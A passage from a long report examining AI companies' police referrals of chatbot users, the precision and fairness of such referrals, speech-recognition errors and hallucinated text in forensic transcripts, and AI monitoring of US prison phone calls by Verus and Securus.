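When The Next Web reviewed Canadian law in late April, no statute required AI companies to report threats they found. The government had tabled a bill to help police obtain data from foreign companies, but the bill would not require those companies to report threats themselves. A federal task force was reviewing the reporting rules and expected to give preliminary advice by the summer. OpenAI's promises are voluntary, and the company can withdraw them. Solomon said they "do not go far enough".

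### Reports that led to charges

In March 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida, wrote to ChatGPT about a woman who had ended a six-month relationship with him. Berrien quotes him in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire: "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month." OpenAI reported him to the FBI.

Zhou pleaded guilty to threatening to kill or injure another person, cyberstalking that involved a credible threat, and an offence of using a communication device, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE. The court gave him eight years' probation and, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, two years of electronic monitoring.

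The evidence beyond the chat log is weaker than the headlines suggest. El Imparcial's *Hombre de Florida usó ChatGPT para describir cómo asesinaría a su exnovia* (2026) reports that Zhou said he had bought several guns and was watching the woman's schedule. Police could have checked these claims, for example through gun dealers' sales records. Proof of a purchase would have been evidence of a plan to act that did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the chat. Because Zhou pleaded guilty, prosecutors did not have to prove either claim at trial. The plea is itself evidence, but a defendant who is offered probation has reasons to plead guilty apart from guilt. None of the three offences was attempted murder, so the conviction does not establish that he would have killed her.

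Zhou's messages included a target, a means and a deadline. OpenAI's older test would probably have caught them, so his case provides little evidence about whether the looser criteria work better.

*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the second Florida case, the arrest of a woman in Bonita Springs who allegedly told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a serious felony in Florida.

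Beyond the chat log, Wilkins reports only that the woman, according to the sheriff, admitted using Claude like a "diary". The admission helps to show that she typed the words. It does not show a plan, and it may weaken the charge, because people do not usually write diaries to frighten a reader. The Counterman ruling requires at least recklessness about how others will take the words. Wilkins thinks the woman did not know that Anthropic's staff could read her chats. If she expected no reader, she can hardly have been reckless about how one would take her words. She has been charged but not convicted, and a court may find the missing proof in other evidence.

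A Brazilian case raises another problem, which is that police may see only part of a conversation. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he meant to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

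If the lawyer is right, investigators had only half of the conversation. At Fairview, the girl's sentence about Thursday answered a friend's question, and the autistic boy in Hamilton County said only "Yeah". A court needs both sides because a user's lines alone may not show that the chatbot proposed a scenario, or that the two were writing a story. They also may not show replies that make the user look worse, such as a warning that he ignored.

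### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to news reports of two cases, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, apparently Zhou's. One of these cases is a conviction and the other is a disputed accusation. The remaining referrals, about 200, have no published outcome.

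Calculating the precision of these referrals, meaning the share that concerned people with a real plan, would require the outcome of every one. OpenAI did not say how many led to arrests or charges, and even those numbers would be a weak substitute, since the Illinois student teacher would count as an arrest. Based on the published figure, precision could be 10 percent (20 of 200 referrals) or 75 percent (150 of 200).

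Deciding which referrals were right is also hard in principle. A man who meant to attack may give up after officers visit him, and he then looks like a man who never meant to. Investigators could partly avoid this problem by counting only the cases in which they found evidence outside the chat, such as a weapon, a written plan or a trip to the target's home. They would undercount correct referrals, but they would no longer be treating the company's suspicion as proof that it was right.

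Precision also leaves out everyone OpenAI did not refer. To estimate how many dangerous people OpenAI misses, outsiders would need to know how many accounts staff reviewed but did not refer, and what those users went on to do. Nobody checks what most users go on to do. OpenAI connected Van Rootselaar's second account to her only because a notorious crime had made her name public.

Rijo lists other gaps. The company gave no total for earlier quarters, so nobody can tell whether its looser criteria produced more referrals. It did not break the figure down by country or separate threats against particular people from wider plots. It also did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, so the false-alarm rate cannot be known either.

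At 200 a quarter, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year from what O'Leary called "hundreds of millions" of users. Gaggle's published rates imply about 960 police contacts a year from several million students. By this rough comparison, Gaggle would contact police dozens of times as often per user. Part of the difference is that Gaggle asks officers to check on suicidal children, while OpenAI's referrals concern harm to others. The rest is probably because OpenAI has a much higher threshold for reporting, or because people read a much smaller share of its conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

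OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and is meant to cover the second half of 2026. The company has not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Suppose a company's reviewers give each of 1,000 flagged accounts a danger score from 1 to 10. Twenty of the accounts belong to people who will attack someone unless the police step in. The company must choose the lowest score at which it will refer an account to the police. Every number in this table is invented.

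| Score needed for a referral (invented) | Accounts referred | Dangerous people referred | Harmless people referred (false positives) | Dangerous people missed (false negatives) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 40% |
| 7 or more | 80 | 14 | 66 | 6 | 17.5% |
| 5 or more | 300 | 19 | 281 | 1 | 6.3% |

If the company lowers its threshold from 9 to 7, it reports six more dangerous people to the police, along with 54 more harmless ones, or nine harmless people for each dangerous one. Lowering it again to 5 adds five dangerous people and 215 harmless ones, or 43 for each. The ratio rises because the company reports its clearest cases first, and the cases it adds later look more and more like ordinary anger, fiction and jokes.

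The first step results in nine police visits to harmless people for each additional dangerous person referred, and a referral does not always stop an attack. If the police prevented only a third of the attacks reported to them, the first step would produce 27 false reports per attack prevented, and the second 129. Whether preventing an attack justifies that many false reports depends on whether a false report leads to a polite conversation on the doorstep or a night in jail.

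The table assumes that reviewers' skill stays the same. With better information, such as a link between a banned user's old and new accounts, reviewers could score people more accurately and make fewer errors of both kinds. Detecting returning users, as OpenAI has promised to do, would help in this way. OpenAI's looser criteria are at least partly a move down the table, so they should produce more false reports as well as fewer misses. We can't estimate how many more false reports from a shooting that the older criteria missed.

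### Whether companies should report more

Supporters of more reporting can point out that a company and the police each see only a fragment of a person's life. In Tumbler Ridge, a referral in June 2025 would have reached a police force that already knew the household. People may also tell chatbots things they tell no one else. Those who attack public figures often hint at their plans beforehand to friends or in a diary. A chatbot log can serve as such a diary, and company staff can read it before an attack.

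Supporters of more reporting can also argue that the police need not arrest anyone. Officers can check for registered guns and earlier calls, then talk to the person, as a school's threat assessment team would. If they did that reliably, companies could justify a much lower threshold for reporting.

A company that reports someone to the police cannot control what they do with the report. Deputies in Illinois jailed a woman whom they soon found to be no threat, and police in Tennessee arrested children whose schools had called the incidents low-level. A company that lowers its reporting threshold because it assumes officers will be gentle is putting other people's liberty at risk.

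More reporting could also cause companies to miss some warnings. OpenAI says that it trains ChatGPT to calm users in distress and direct them to help. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may confide in a chatbot because he thinks that nobody else will know. If he learns that the company might tell the police, he may say nothing, or move to a program on his own computer that no company monitors. He would then miss ChatGPT's advice, and the company would have nothing to report. Neither side cites a study that measures how many users would do this.

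Referrals also raise a problem of fairness. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, but its account of the process mentions no way to contest a referral, and people who do not know they were reported cannot correct the report. The lawsuits push companies toward reporting, because families of the dead can sue a company that did not alert the police, while a harmless person it reported may never find out where the police got their information. Without an outside standard, companies have reason to refer doubtful cases and leave the police to deal with the consequences.

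OpenAI has also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify when they may need support. Someone close to the user can sometimes quickly tell a joke from a plan, as the student teacher's roommates presumably could. But notifying a contact instead of the police would be dangerous when the user is violent, because the contact may live in the same house. Van Rootselaar's first two victims were her mother and her half-brother.

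## Experiments on machine transcripts of poor recordings and regional accents

In the cases so far, the students, the student teacher and the chatbot users typed their messages, so the software at least received the words they had chosen. When the speech comes from a phone call or a hidden microphone, automatic speech recognition (ASR) has to work out the words first.

### How the software chooses words

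Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, describe how the technology has developed. Older systems had an acoustic model that matched the recording to speech sounds, a pronunciation model that matched those sounds to letters, and a language model that scored which words were likely to follow one another. Newer systems, such as OpenAI's Whisper, do all of this in a single neural network trained on huge collections of recordings and their transcripts. In both designs the software looks for the most probable words, given the sound and the patterns of language in its training data. The older systems made the trade-off explicit:

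score of a wording = probability of the sound given the wording × probability of the wording

Suppose a man on a bad phone line says that he has gum in his pocket. In this example, with invented numbers, the software gives "gum" a probability of 0.6 and "gun" 0.4 based on the blurred sound. But "gun" followed similar words three times as often in the training data, so the language model gives "gun" 0.003 and "gum" 0.001. The software multiplies the two probabilities for each word, gets 0.0012 for "gun" and 0.0006 for "gum", and writes "gun".

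Like people, transcription systems fill in unclear sound with likely words. This works well for ordinary conversation but worse for anything rare in the training data, such as slang, a village name or a dialect's grammar. Unless the system also reports its confidence in each word, a reader can't tell which words were guessed.

The method also explains why ASR errors tend to be fluent. In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, a submission to a House of Lords inquiry, Harrington gives the example of a speaker who broke off mid-word: "He does a cooki- he does cooking now." The software wrote "He does a cookie. He is cooking now," which reads well but includes a cookie the speaker never mentioned.

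### What word error rate leaves out

To measure accuracy, researchers compare the software's transcript with one that a person has prepared carefully. They count the words the software got wrong (substitutions), left out (deletions) and added (insertions):

word error rate (WER) = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Harrington and colleagues show what this measure hides by taking a four-word sentence and making one error of each type.

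| Transcript | Type of error | WER | Effect on an alibi |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was at home | none | 0% | the speaker claims one |
| He was at home | substitution | 25% | someone else gets it |
| I was home | deletion | 25% | none |
| I was not at home | insertion | 25% | the speaker denies it |

An advertised error rate doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a system makes. On November 25, 2026, the best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, had an average word error rate of about 4.4 percent. The best result was about 2 percent for people reading aloud and between 5 and 12 percent for spontaneous speech. These rates are much lower than in 2005, when the best systems got 20 to 30 percent of words wrong, but a 5 percent rate still means about one error in every twenty words.

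### Thirteen men with good microphones

To find out what the errors consist of, Harrington and colleagues used recordings of thirteen British men aged 19 to 29, from Bradford and Leicester, all with regional accents and some from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds. The men had chatted in pairs in a quiet room, each wearing his own microphone, conditions in which ASR ought to do well. The linguists ran about five minutes of each man's speech through CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper whose makers say it invents much less text.

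The software made 1,341 errors, roughly a hundred per man, which affected about 10 percent of the transcripts. Substitutions made up 59 percent of the errors, deletions 37 percent and insertions 4 percent. In one place the software skipped eleven seconds of speech, or around 50 words.

The linguists then judged each substitution in context and found that 88.5 percent changed the meaning. Some changes were small, such as "I don't know that" for "I didn't know that". Others reversed a statement, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". In seventeen places the software swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage. "Both of us" became "both of you", an error that in a conspiracy case would remove the speaker from the group.

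Transcription errors that produce nonsense are safer than errors that make sense. Anyone who reads "good monkey" where a man said "Gurmukhi", the script in which many Sikhs write Punjabi, will probably go back to the recording. But 26.5 percent of the substitutions made sense, sounded like the original and changed the meaning. That is about 210 errors in 65 minutes of speech, or about three a minute, that a reader would have little reason to question.

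The software transcribed names inconsistently. It got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and otherwise wrote things like "Baffin", "Brazil" and "profile". An investigator who finds a town's name correct in one place can't assume it will be correct elsewhere.

In 69 places the linguists could not make out what the man had said. The software supplied words for 57 of these and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. The study leaves all 69 out of its error count, because nobody has a correct transcript to compare them with. These passages might matter most in a criminal case, and a reader of the transcript would not know that the supplied words were guesses.

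The study was small, it tested one system whose makers have since released a new version, and the linguists' judgments about meaning were partly subjective. It included no speakers with a standard accent, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from accent and how much from unscripted speech. The results may also make the software look better than it was, because the linguists built the correct transcript by editing the software's own. Their first rounds of editing missed several errors, and a few may have survived the later rounds.

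### A band rehearsal with four voices

Police recordings often have much worse sound than this. Loakes (2024), in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, compared eight commercial systems on two iPhone recordings, mostly in 2023. In the clear recording, an Irish woman spent eight seconds introducing herself. Several systems made few or no errors, although one transcribed "Galway" as "Norway". The other recording was 44 seconds of a band rehearsal in which a woman and three men, at varying distances from the phone, talked over one another and the instruments.

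The rehearsal recording contained 116 words. Google's system returned an error message and no transcript. Sonix, another service, wrote 53 words, about 20 of them correct. It turned a question about a hand signal into "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?", which a detective who already had a suspect in mind could treat as evidence.

Whisper did best, but its results changed from one version to the next. In March 2023 it transcribed 21 words, all correct. In June it produced 80 words, 58 of them correct, and in August it produced even more, with slightly more errors than its best June attempt. The June version had a far better word error rate than the March one, at 50 percent against 82. The March transcript might still be preferable as evidence. It left out most of the conversation but contained no wrong words, while nothing in the June transcript showed which 22 of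 its 80 words were wrong.

Even the file format affected the transcript. In August, Whisper transcribed one copy of the recording almost correctly, as "What about another big drum fill?", but transcribed a compressed copy as "What about not being comfortable with my weight?"

When researchers asked 40 people to transcribe a section of the rehearsal recording, even the best 11 got only 50 to 62 percent of it right. Whisper at its best was therefore about as accurate as some of the better human listeners. Loakes concluded that such sound is unsuitable for automatic transcription, and these results suggest caution about unaided human transcription too.

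Loakes tested one short clip, on systems that their makers have since replaced, so the 50 percent result is not an estimate of how systems perform in 2026. The leaderboard suggests that today's systems would do better, but it ranks them on a curated set of recordings, which may not resemble audio from a microphone hidden in a car. In her evidence to the Lords, Harrington wrote that AI had "currently no place" in transcribing poor-quality forensic audio. She saw more promise in police interviews, where the sound is better and a person can check the result. She and her colleagues later argued that a system should be tested on realistic recordings from the job it is meant to do.

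### Error rates for African American English

Many Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English. In the best-known measurement of how automatic speech recognition (ASR) handles Black speakers, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems in 2020. The average word error rate (WER) was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*). The gap was just as wide when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that the main problem was how the systems handled pronunciation.

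Scott and colleagues measured a smaller gap, with average error rates of 20 percent for Black speakers and 15 percent for white speakers across four commercial systems. Apple's and Google's systems each made errors on ten more words in every hundred for Black speakers than for white speakers, Amazon's made errors on only two more, and IBM's did equally badly for both groups. The 2022 test had only four speakers in each group, so one unusual voice could shift an average. The speakers also read single words inside a fixed phrase, so the test did not cover AAE's grammar.

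Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five speech recognition models of three different designs on real conversation, using 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 speakers. The study can't show how wide the racial gap is now, because more than a third of the utterances came from interviews recorded in the 1960s and it had no comparison group of white speakers.

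The study is more useful for explaining where the errors come from. AAE speakers often drop a present-tense "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and, like many other English speakers, may shorten the end of a word such as "test" to "tes'". The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while the shortened ending mostly caused errors in that word. When both occurred, their effects added up, with no clear sign that one made the other worse. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors that came with these features.

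Average error can therefore fall while the gap between accents remains. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2026 evaluation by Metzger and colleagues of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. It found that the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

Some of these errors change what a speaker appears to be doing. In AAE, "be" can mark something that happens regularly. Software may turn "be comin'" into "became", which replaces a habit with a single past event.

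Human professionals make the same kind of mistake. In *Testifying while Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld, Hancock and Clark played everyday African American English sentences to 27 court reporters in Philadelphia, whose certification requires at least 95 percent accuracy. The reporters got about 83 percent of the words right and transcribed about 60 percent of the sentences without error. They correctly paraphrased what they had heard about a third of the time. One speaker said "He don't be in that neighborhood", meaning that the man isn't usually there. A reporter wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood", which changed a statement about someone's habits into a statement about plans.

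The Philadelphia court reporters' error rate of about 17 percent is lower than the 35 percent that Koenecke's team found for software, but the two studies used different recordings, so the difference may not reflect skill alone. The Philadelphia result shows that an official court transcript of an AAE speaker can't be assumed correct when it is used to judge a machine's transcript. Even an accurate transcript doesn't guarantee a fair judgment of what a dialect speaker meant.

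### Sentences nobody said

ASR systems sometimes write text when nobody is speaking, which researchers call hallucination. WER can't measure this on a silent recording, because it divides the number of errors by the number of words in the correct transcript, and here that number is zero.

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and another group of colleagues examined invented text in transcripts from OpenAI's system. According to the summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), about 1 percent of the transcripts contained text with no basis in the recording, and roughly 38 percent of those inventions were potentially harmful or misleading. One speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript added that he had killed a number of people. Invented text was more common for speakers who paused for longer, which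 is a symptom of aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

Even if only 1% of transcripts contain invented text, false threats could be as common as real ones when real threats are rare. Suppose that one call in 10,000 contains a real threat and that Whisper's 2024 rates apply. Whisper would then invent harmful or misleading text in 38 of every 10,000 calls. If just one of those 38 inventions read like a threat, the software would produce as many false threats as there were real ones.

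The problem has persisted; in a 2025 test, Barański and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of clips without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88 percent for the same model on a different set of sounds. The difference shows how much the rate depends on the noise. Aparin and colleagues cut their rate to 27.33 percent by adjusting the model's internal activity as it processed the sound, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

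Other companies' systems also produce text when there is no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about recognising whispered speech and not about OpenAI's Whisper, tested several systems on files that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2 percent of the files. The paper's own system, which its developers trained to take account of uncertain sound, did so for 4.5 percent, so developers can reduce the problem considerably by training for it.

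Much of the text that transcription software invents consists of harmless stock phrases, such as the closing lines of video subtitles, and a filter can delete the common ones. The filter would not catch a one-off invented sentence about a killing. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) argues that a plausible sentence written over silence is worse than an error message, because no later step can detect that it is wrong.

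Clear, continuous speech seems to be much less risky. Among their thirteen men, Harrington and colleagues found one error of this type, a fifteen-word utterance that appeared twice. The risk is greater in recordings with long gaps or background noise, such as an open phone line or a hidden microphone in an empty room.

### How a transcript changes what people hear

The usual answer to these errors is that a person will check the transcript. Harrington and colleagues cite the College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, among the bodies that give this answer. Priming, in which a transcript or an expectation makes a listener hear particular words in unclear sound, weakens this safeguard. Listeners combine the sound with what they already know, and the worse the sound, the more they depend on what they know.

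Helen Fraser, a linguist at the University of Melbourne, has studied priming with recordings from real cases. One was the emergency call David Bain made in New Zealand in 1994 after his family was shot. Years later, a detective thought he could hear Bain say "I shot the prick" in a stretch of laboured breathing. Fraser, Stevenson and Marks played the call to volunteers for *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (2011). Listeners seldom heard those words unprompted. Many more heard them after the researchers suggested them, and some still did when given reason to doubt the suggestion. New Zealand's Supreme Court kept the disputed words from the jury at Bain's 2009 retrial, where he was acquitted.

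Police officers' own expectations can influence how they interpret a recording. Richard Rhodes, a forensic speech expert, once received a recording of people who officers believed were discussing weights of drugs. An independent transcript showed that the speakers were discussing how much they could lift in the gym.

Software has an advantage over a detective because it has no information about the case, but its wrong guesses can still happen to sound incriminating. In a test on a recording from a noisy pub, one system transcribed "dragon curry" as "drug coverage".

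A machine transcript can also prime the person who checks it. Harrington and her colleagues at York gave volunteers an ASR transcript and asked them to correct it against the recording. The transcript had "Yeah I know" where the speaker said "But yeah, no", which turned a denial into an admission. Only 40 percent corrected the error. In a later pilot study, fewer than half corrected wrong place names and pronouns, although the sound was good. Training doesn't remove the effect, since the linguists who corrected the thirteen men's transcripts also missed errors at first.

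Reviewers of flags are in a worse position than these volunteers. They see the transcript and know that a program flagged it as dangerous, so they have two reasons to hear a threat. Agencies could reduce the effect by having reviewers listen first, write down what they hear and only then look at the machine's version. Forensic experts already work in roughly this way. They start with no information about the case, write several drafts, usually involve a second transcriber and learn the relevant facts late.

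Rhodes estimates that indistinct audio takes 60 to 100 times its length to transcribe, so a ten-minute recording would need between ten and seventeen hours. No agency could do that for every flagged call, but it could for the few recordings on which it means to base a charge. A shorter version, in which a single reviewer would listen blind to just the sentence in question, would take minutes.

### What courts do with unclear recordings

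Australian law treats the recording as the evidence and the transcript as an aid to hearing it, an approach the High Court set out in *Butera v DPP* (1987). When a recording is indistinct, however, the transcript may determine what the jurors hear. Courts have also accepted transcripts from police officers who had listened to a recording many times, treating the officers as "ad hoc experts". French and Fraser argued against this practice in 2018, and the gym conversation shows why. Repeated listening can make someone who already believes a theory more certain without making the transcript more accurate. Having a judge compare the transcript with the sound before the jury sees it does little to help, because the transcript primes the judge as well.

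Fraser told the House of Lords Public Services Committee that people notice errors in such transcripts far less often than expected, and that "we have had many miscarriages of justice" as a result (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). The committee was inquiring into police transcription in England and Wales.

At the same hearing, Kate Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, said that a prosecutor and a police officer usually read extracts of a police interview transcript aloud, like a script, instead of playing the recording, even when the sound is good. Jurors then judge the defendant's tone from the voice of someone on the other side of the case. When a remark's meaning depends on whether the speaker was laughing, as Watts's did, the reading could remove the best evidence of what the speaker meant.

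England has few safeguards for transcripts of indistinct recordings. The Forensic Science Regulator's code doesn't bind the experts who make them, so nobody has to show that a method works before using it. Harrington believes that people without expert training, often police employees, produce most of these transcripts, and that in practice courts leave the jury to judge their quality. She objects that jurors can't both depend on a transcript to understand a recording and decide whether the transcript is right. If the two sides offer rival versions, the one jurors see first, usually the prosecution's, has an advantage. She recommends settling disputes about the words before a transcript reaches the jury, and letting jurors listen through good headphones in a quiet room.

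Machine transcripts are now entering this system. Freedom of information responses showed that several police forces were exploring ASR for body-worn video and emergency calls, and some evidence-storage products can create a transcript with one click. Officers might read that transcript long before any expert hears the recording.

The Public Services Committee's *Police transcription* (2025) lists the exchange of letters that ended the inquiry. The committee wrote to the policing minister, Sarah Jones, in December 2025, and she replied for the government on February 10, 2026. The exchange did not change the rules of evidence. The Ministry of Justice has introduced Justice Transcribe, which transcribes and summarises probation meetings. The ministry regularly publishes the number of meetings summarised and an estimate of the time saved, but according to Harrington and colleagues it publishes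 no measure of accuracy.

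## Monitoring of prison telephone calls

Prisons and jails in the United States routinely record prisoners' calls, and a message at the start warns both speakers. Until recently, staff had time to listen to few of them. In *US prisons and jails using AI to mass-monitor millions of inmate calls* (Francescani, 2019), John Shaffer, who worked in Pennsylvania prisons and jails for 31 years, recalls that the penitentiary at Walla Walla, Washington, had tower officers listen to calls for hours at night, which "never really worked". He said most calls are innocuous. Software that transcribes speech now lets a prison search every call, including the words of relatives and friends whom nobody suspects.

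### Verus and its lists of slang

LEO Technologies, also known as LeoTech, began marketing its Verus system in 2017. Verus collects recordings from a prison's existing phone system, and Amazon's transcription service turns them into text. The software then searches the text for keywords, phrases and regional slang on a list compiled by LEO investigators, who work inside the agencies that buy the service. According to Route Fifty's *AI on the line* (2021), the lists target talk about weapons, contraband, gangs, killings, assaults, threats to inmates and suicide. When the system detects suspicious language, the investigators notify prison staff or the police, who decide whether to search a cell, question someone or send a counsellor.

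The lists have to be local because slang varies from place to place. Corrections officials told Francescani that prisoners in Alabama call an AK-47 rifle a "stick", while prisoners elsewhere call it a "tube", a "mower" or a "chopper". In Los Angeles, methamphetamine may be "glass" or "window". These words have everyday meanings, so a list that flags "mower" as a word for the rifle will also flag a man asking who will fix his mother's mower. An investigator who plays the call can dismiss the flag in seconds and see exactly which word caused it.

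The company has since moved beyond fixed lists. LeoTech's product page, *Verus AI*, describes a tool that suggests related terms, including slang and misspellings, based on context. LeoTech also advertises software that analyzes the meaning of conversations and AI agents that carry out multi-step investigative tasks. The company promises that investigators make every decision, but not that they listen to the recording first. An investigator who reads only the transcript works from its errors too. These errors are more frequent for Black speakers, and Black men in the United States are about six times as likely as white men to be in prison.

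In May 2026 the federal Bureau of Prisons awarded LEO a five-year contract worth more than $106 million. The company told Correctional News that more than 250 facilities use Verus and that it has processed 4.2 billion minutes of prisoners' communications (*Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract*).

### Securus and the search for planning

Securus Technologies and Global Tel Link run most of the phone systems in American prisons and jails. In 2023 Securus began building AI models from its large archive of recorded calls. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* summarises what the company told MIT Technology Review, which first reported the project in 2025. Securus trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and had spent a year testing a broader one at locations it would not name.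 Its president, Kevin Elder, said the aim was to detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated", in time to stop them.

The model can process phone and video calls, text messages and emails. It flags conversations that seem to show planning, and a human agent then examines them and decides whether to act. Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes* adds that Securus could build separate models for particular states or counties.

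A model that interprets intent from a whole conversation could flag two people arranging a delivery even if they used no word on a keyword list. But an agent may find it harder to see what caused the flag, and harder to dismiss it, than with a keyword match.

Elder's phrase also describes something that is difficult to check. If a prisoner wonders aloud about smuggling in tobacco and then does nothing, no later event will settle whether he meant it. As with OpenAI's referrals, evidence from outside the conversation can confirm some flags, but the absence of a crime doesn't prove the others wrong. A company could count every flag that no crime followed as a crime prevented.

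### The successes that companies cite

LEO gave Francescani part of the transcript of an October 2019 call from the jail in Suffolk County, New York. A prisoner allegedly threatened to kill the prosecutor, his own family and the judge, whom he named. He said that if he had to stay beyond November, "I'm killing them all when I get out", and added that he meant it. The threat was conditional, like Watts's remark about the president, but there was no laughter or political debate to soften it. Investigators had good reason to follow it up, though an angry man on the phone may want sympathy more than revenge. The inquiry was still open when the story appeared.

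In two other cases, evidence beyond the words supported the interpretation of the call. LEO's chief executive said that reviewers of a flagged video call saw a Glock pistol in the hand of a 16-year-old girl who talked of returning to school to "even the score." He would not say where this happened, so nobody could check it. In Birmingham, Alabama, a jailed man asked his family to fetch a locked camera case from his impounded car and told them the code. Police got a warrant, reached the car first and found cocaine, heroin and a sedative in the case. A retired sheriff's commander gave Francescani this account.

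In a reply to critics, LEO Technologies said that Verus had been "involved in" 88 suicide prevention incidents in 2019. That number has the same weakness as Gaggle's count of lives saved, since some of those prisoners would have survived without the alert. Securus says that its monitoring has helped to stop human trafficking, smuggling and gang activity, but gave no specific examples of how the AI contributed.

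Utah's prison system reports that AI monitoring of communications produced 6 to 10 actionable leads a day and prevented more than 30 security incidents in 90 days. The figures come from a document on the website of NASCIO (2026), an association of state governments' technology chiefs. If leads arrived every day, there were 540 to 900 over that period, or roughly one prevented incident for every 18 to 30 leads. The rest may have been useful in other ways or led nowhere.

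The most informative numbers come from Suffolk County, because reporters obtained them through public records requests. *AI surveillance takes U.S. prisons by storm*, Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski's investigation for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, found that Verus monitored more than 2.5 million calls there between April 2019 and May 2020. The county counted 96 "actionable intelligence reports" from those calls, about one for every 26,000.

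Precision can't be calculated from those two numbers, since it also depends on how many calls the software flagged, but they show how accurate the software would have to be. If the 96 reports covered every call that mattered, and the software wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the others, staff would have had about 25,000 false alarms to review, roughly 60 a day, and fewer than one flag in 250 would have been right.

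LeoTech's product page gives no rate of false alarms or misses, and neither does *The Unexpected Frontier for AI* (Elder and Matthew, 2025), a sponsored article by Securus's president and its technology chief. No independent test of either system appears to have been published. The law student Cristina Pullen wrote in December 2025 that studies of LeoTech's and Securus's accuracy were still needed.

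### Searches that had little to do with crime

Suffolk County had asked the federal government for $700,000 to fight gangs and violent crime, but the records that Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski obtained show a wider range of uses. Deputies circulated regular bulletins about prisoners the system had flagged for illegally collecting unemployment benefits. Officials sometimes searched for "mara", a Spanish word that can mean a gang or simply a group of friends. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that such searches could put innocent people on lists of gang associates, with no way to find out or get their names removed. The records do not include a count of people the searches wrongly linked to gangs.

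During the pandemic LEO added words such as "cough" and "infection". In one flagged call a Suffolk prisoner told his father that the jail was covering up a COVID-19 outbreak, and the two discussed contacting the media. A report on the call went to nearly a dozen prison staff and LEO employees. The Intercept (2020) found an example in LEO's brochure of the software flagging an exchange solely because of what the person outside the prison said.

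LEO defends monitoring by saying that prisoners often hide health problems from staff for fear of retaliation but speak more frankly to their families, so monitoring could get them a doctor or alert managers that they lack basic necessities. That is possible, but the jail learned from the report on the Suffolk call which prisoner was thinking of talking to reporters. The software may have interpreted his words correctly, but he was in danger because the jail received the interpretation.

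In Calhoun County, Alabama, the authorities used Verus to find calls in which prisoners said the jail was clean, because the sheriff hoped these would help him against lawsuits. A LEO executive cited this as a selling point in an email to the jail in Cook County, Illinois, which decided that the system was too expensive. The calls are nearly worthless as evidence about the jail, because a search for praise will find some in almost any large archive, and prisoners who know that staff may be listening, or who want to reassure their families, have reasons to say that things are fine.

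### Learning what staff found suspicious

Neither Scripps News nor Prison Phone Justice reports how Securus chose examples from the Texas calls to teach its software to recognise the planning of crimes. Elder spoke of pointing a large language model at the archive, so the model may have learned mostly from unlabelled conversation. Even so, someone has to define a suspicious call for the model, through labelled examples or written instructions. Prisons' existing labels are past flags, disciplinary reports and prosecutions, all of which began when a member of staff or a police officer became suspicious.

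Monitoring can go wrong, as in this hypothetical example. The men in each of two prison wings make 10,000 calls, 100 of which are about smuggling. Staff distrust the men in wing A and listen to more of their calls.

| | Wing A | Wing B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls about smuggling | 100 | 100 |
| Share of calls staff listened to | 40% | 10% |
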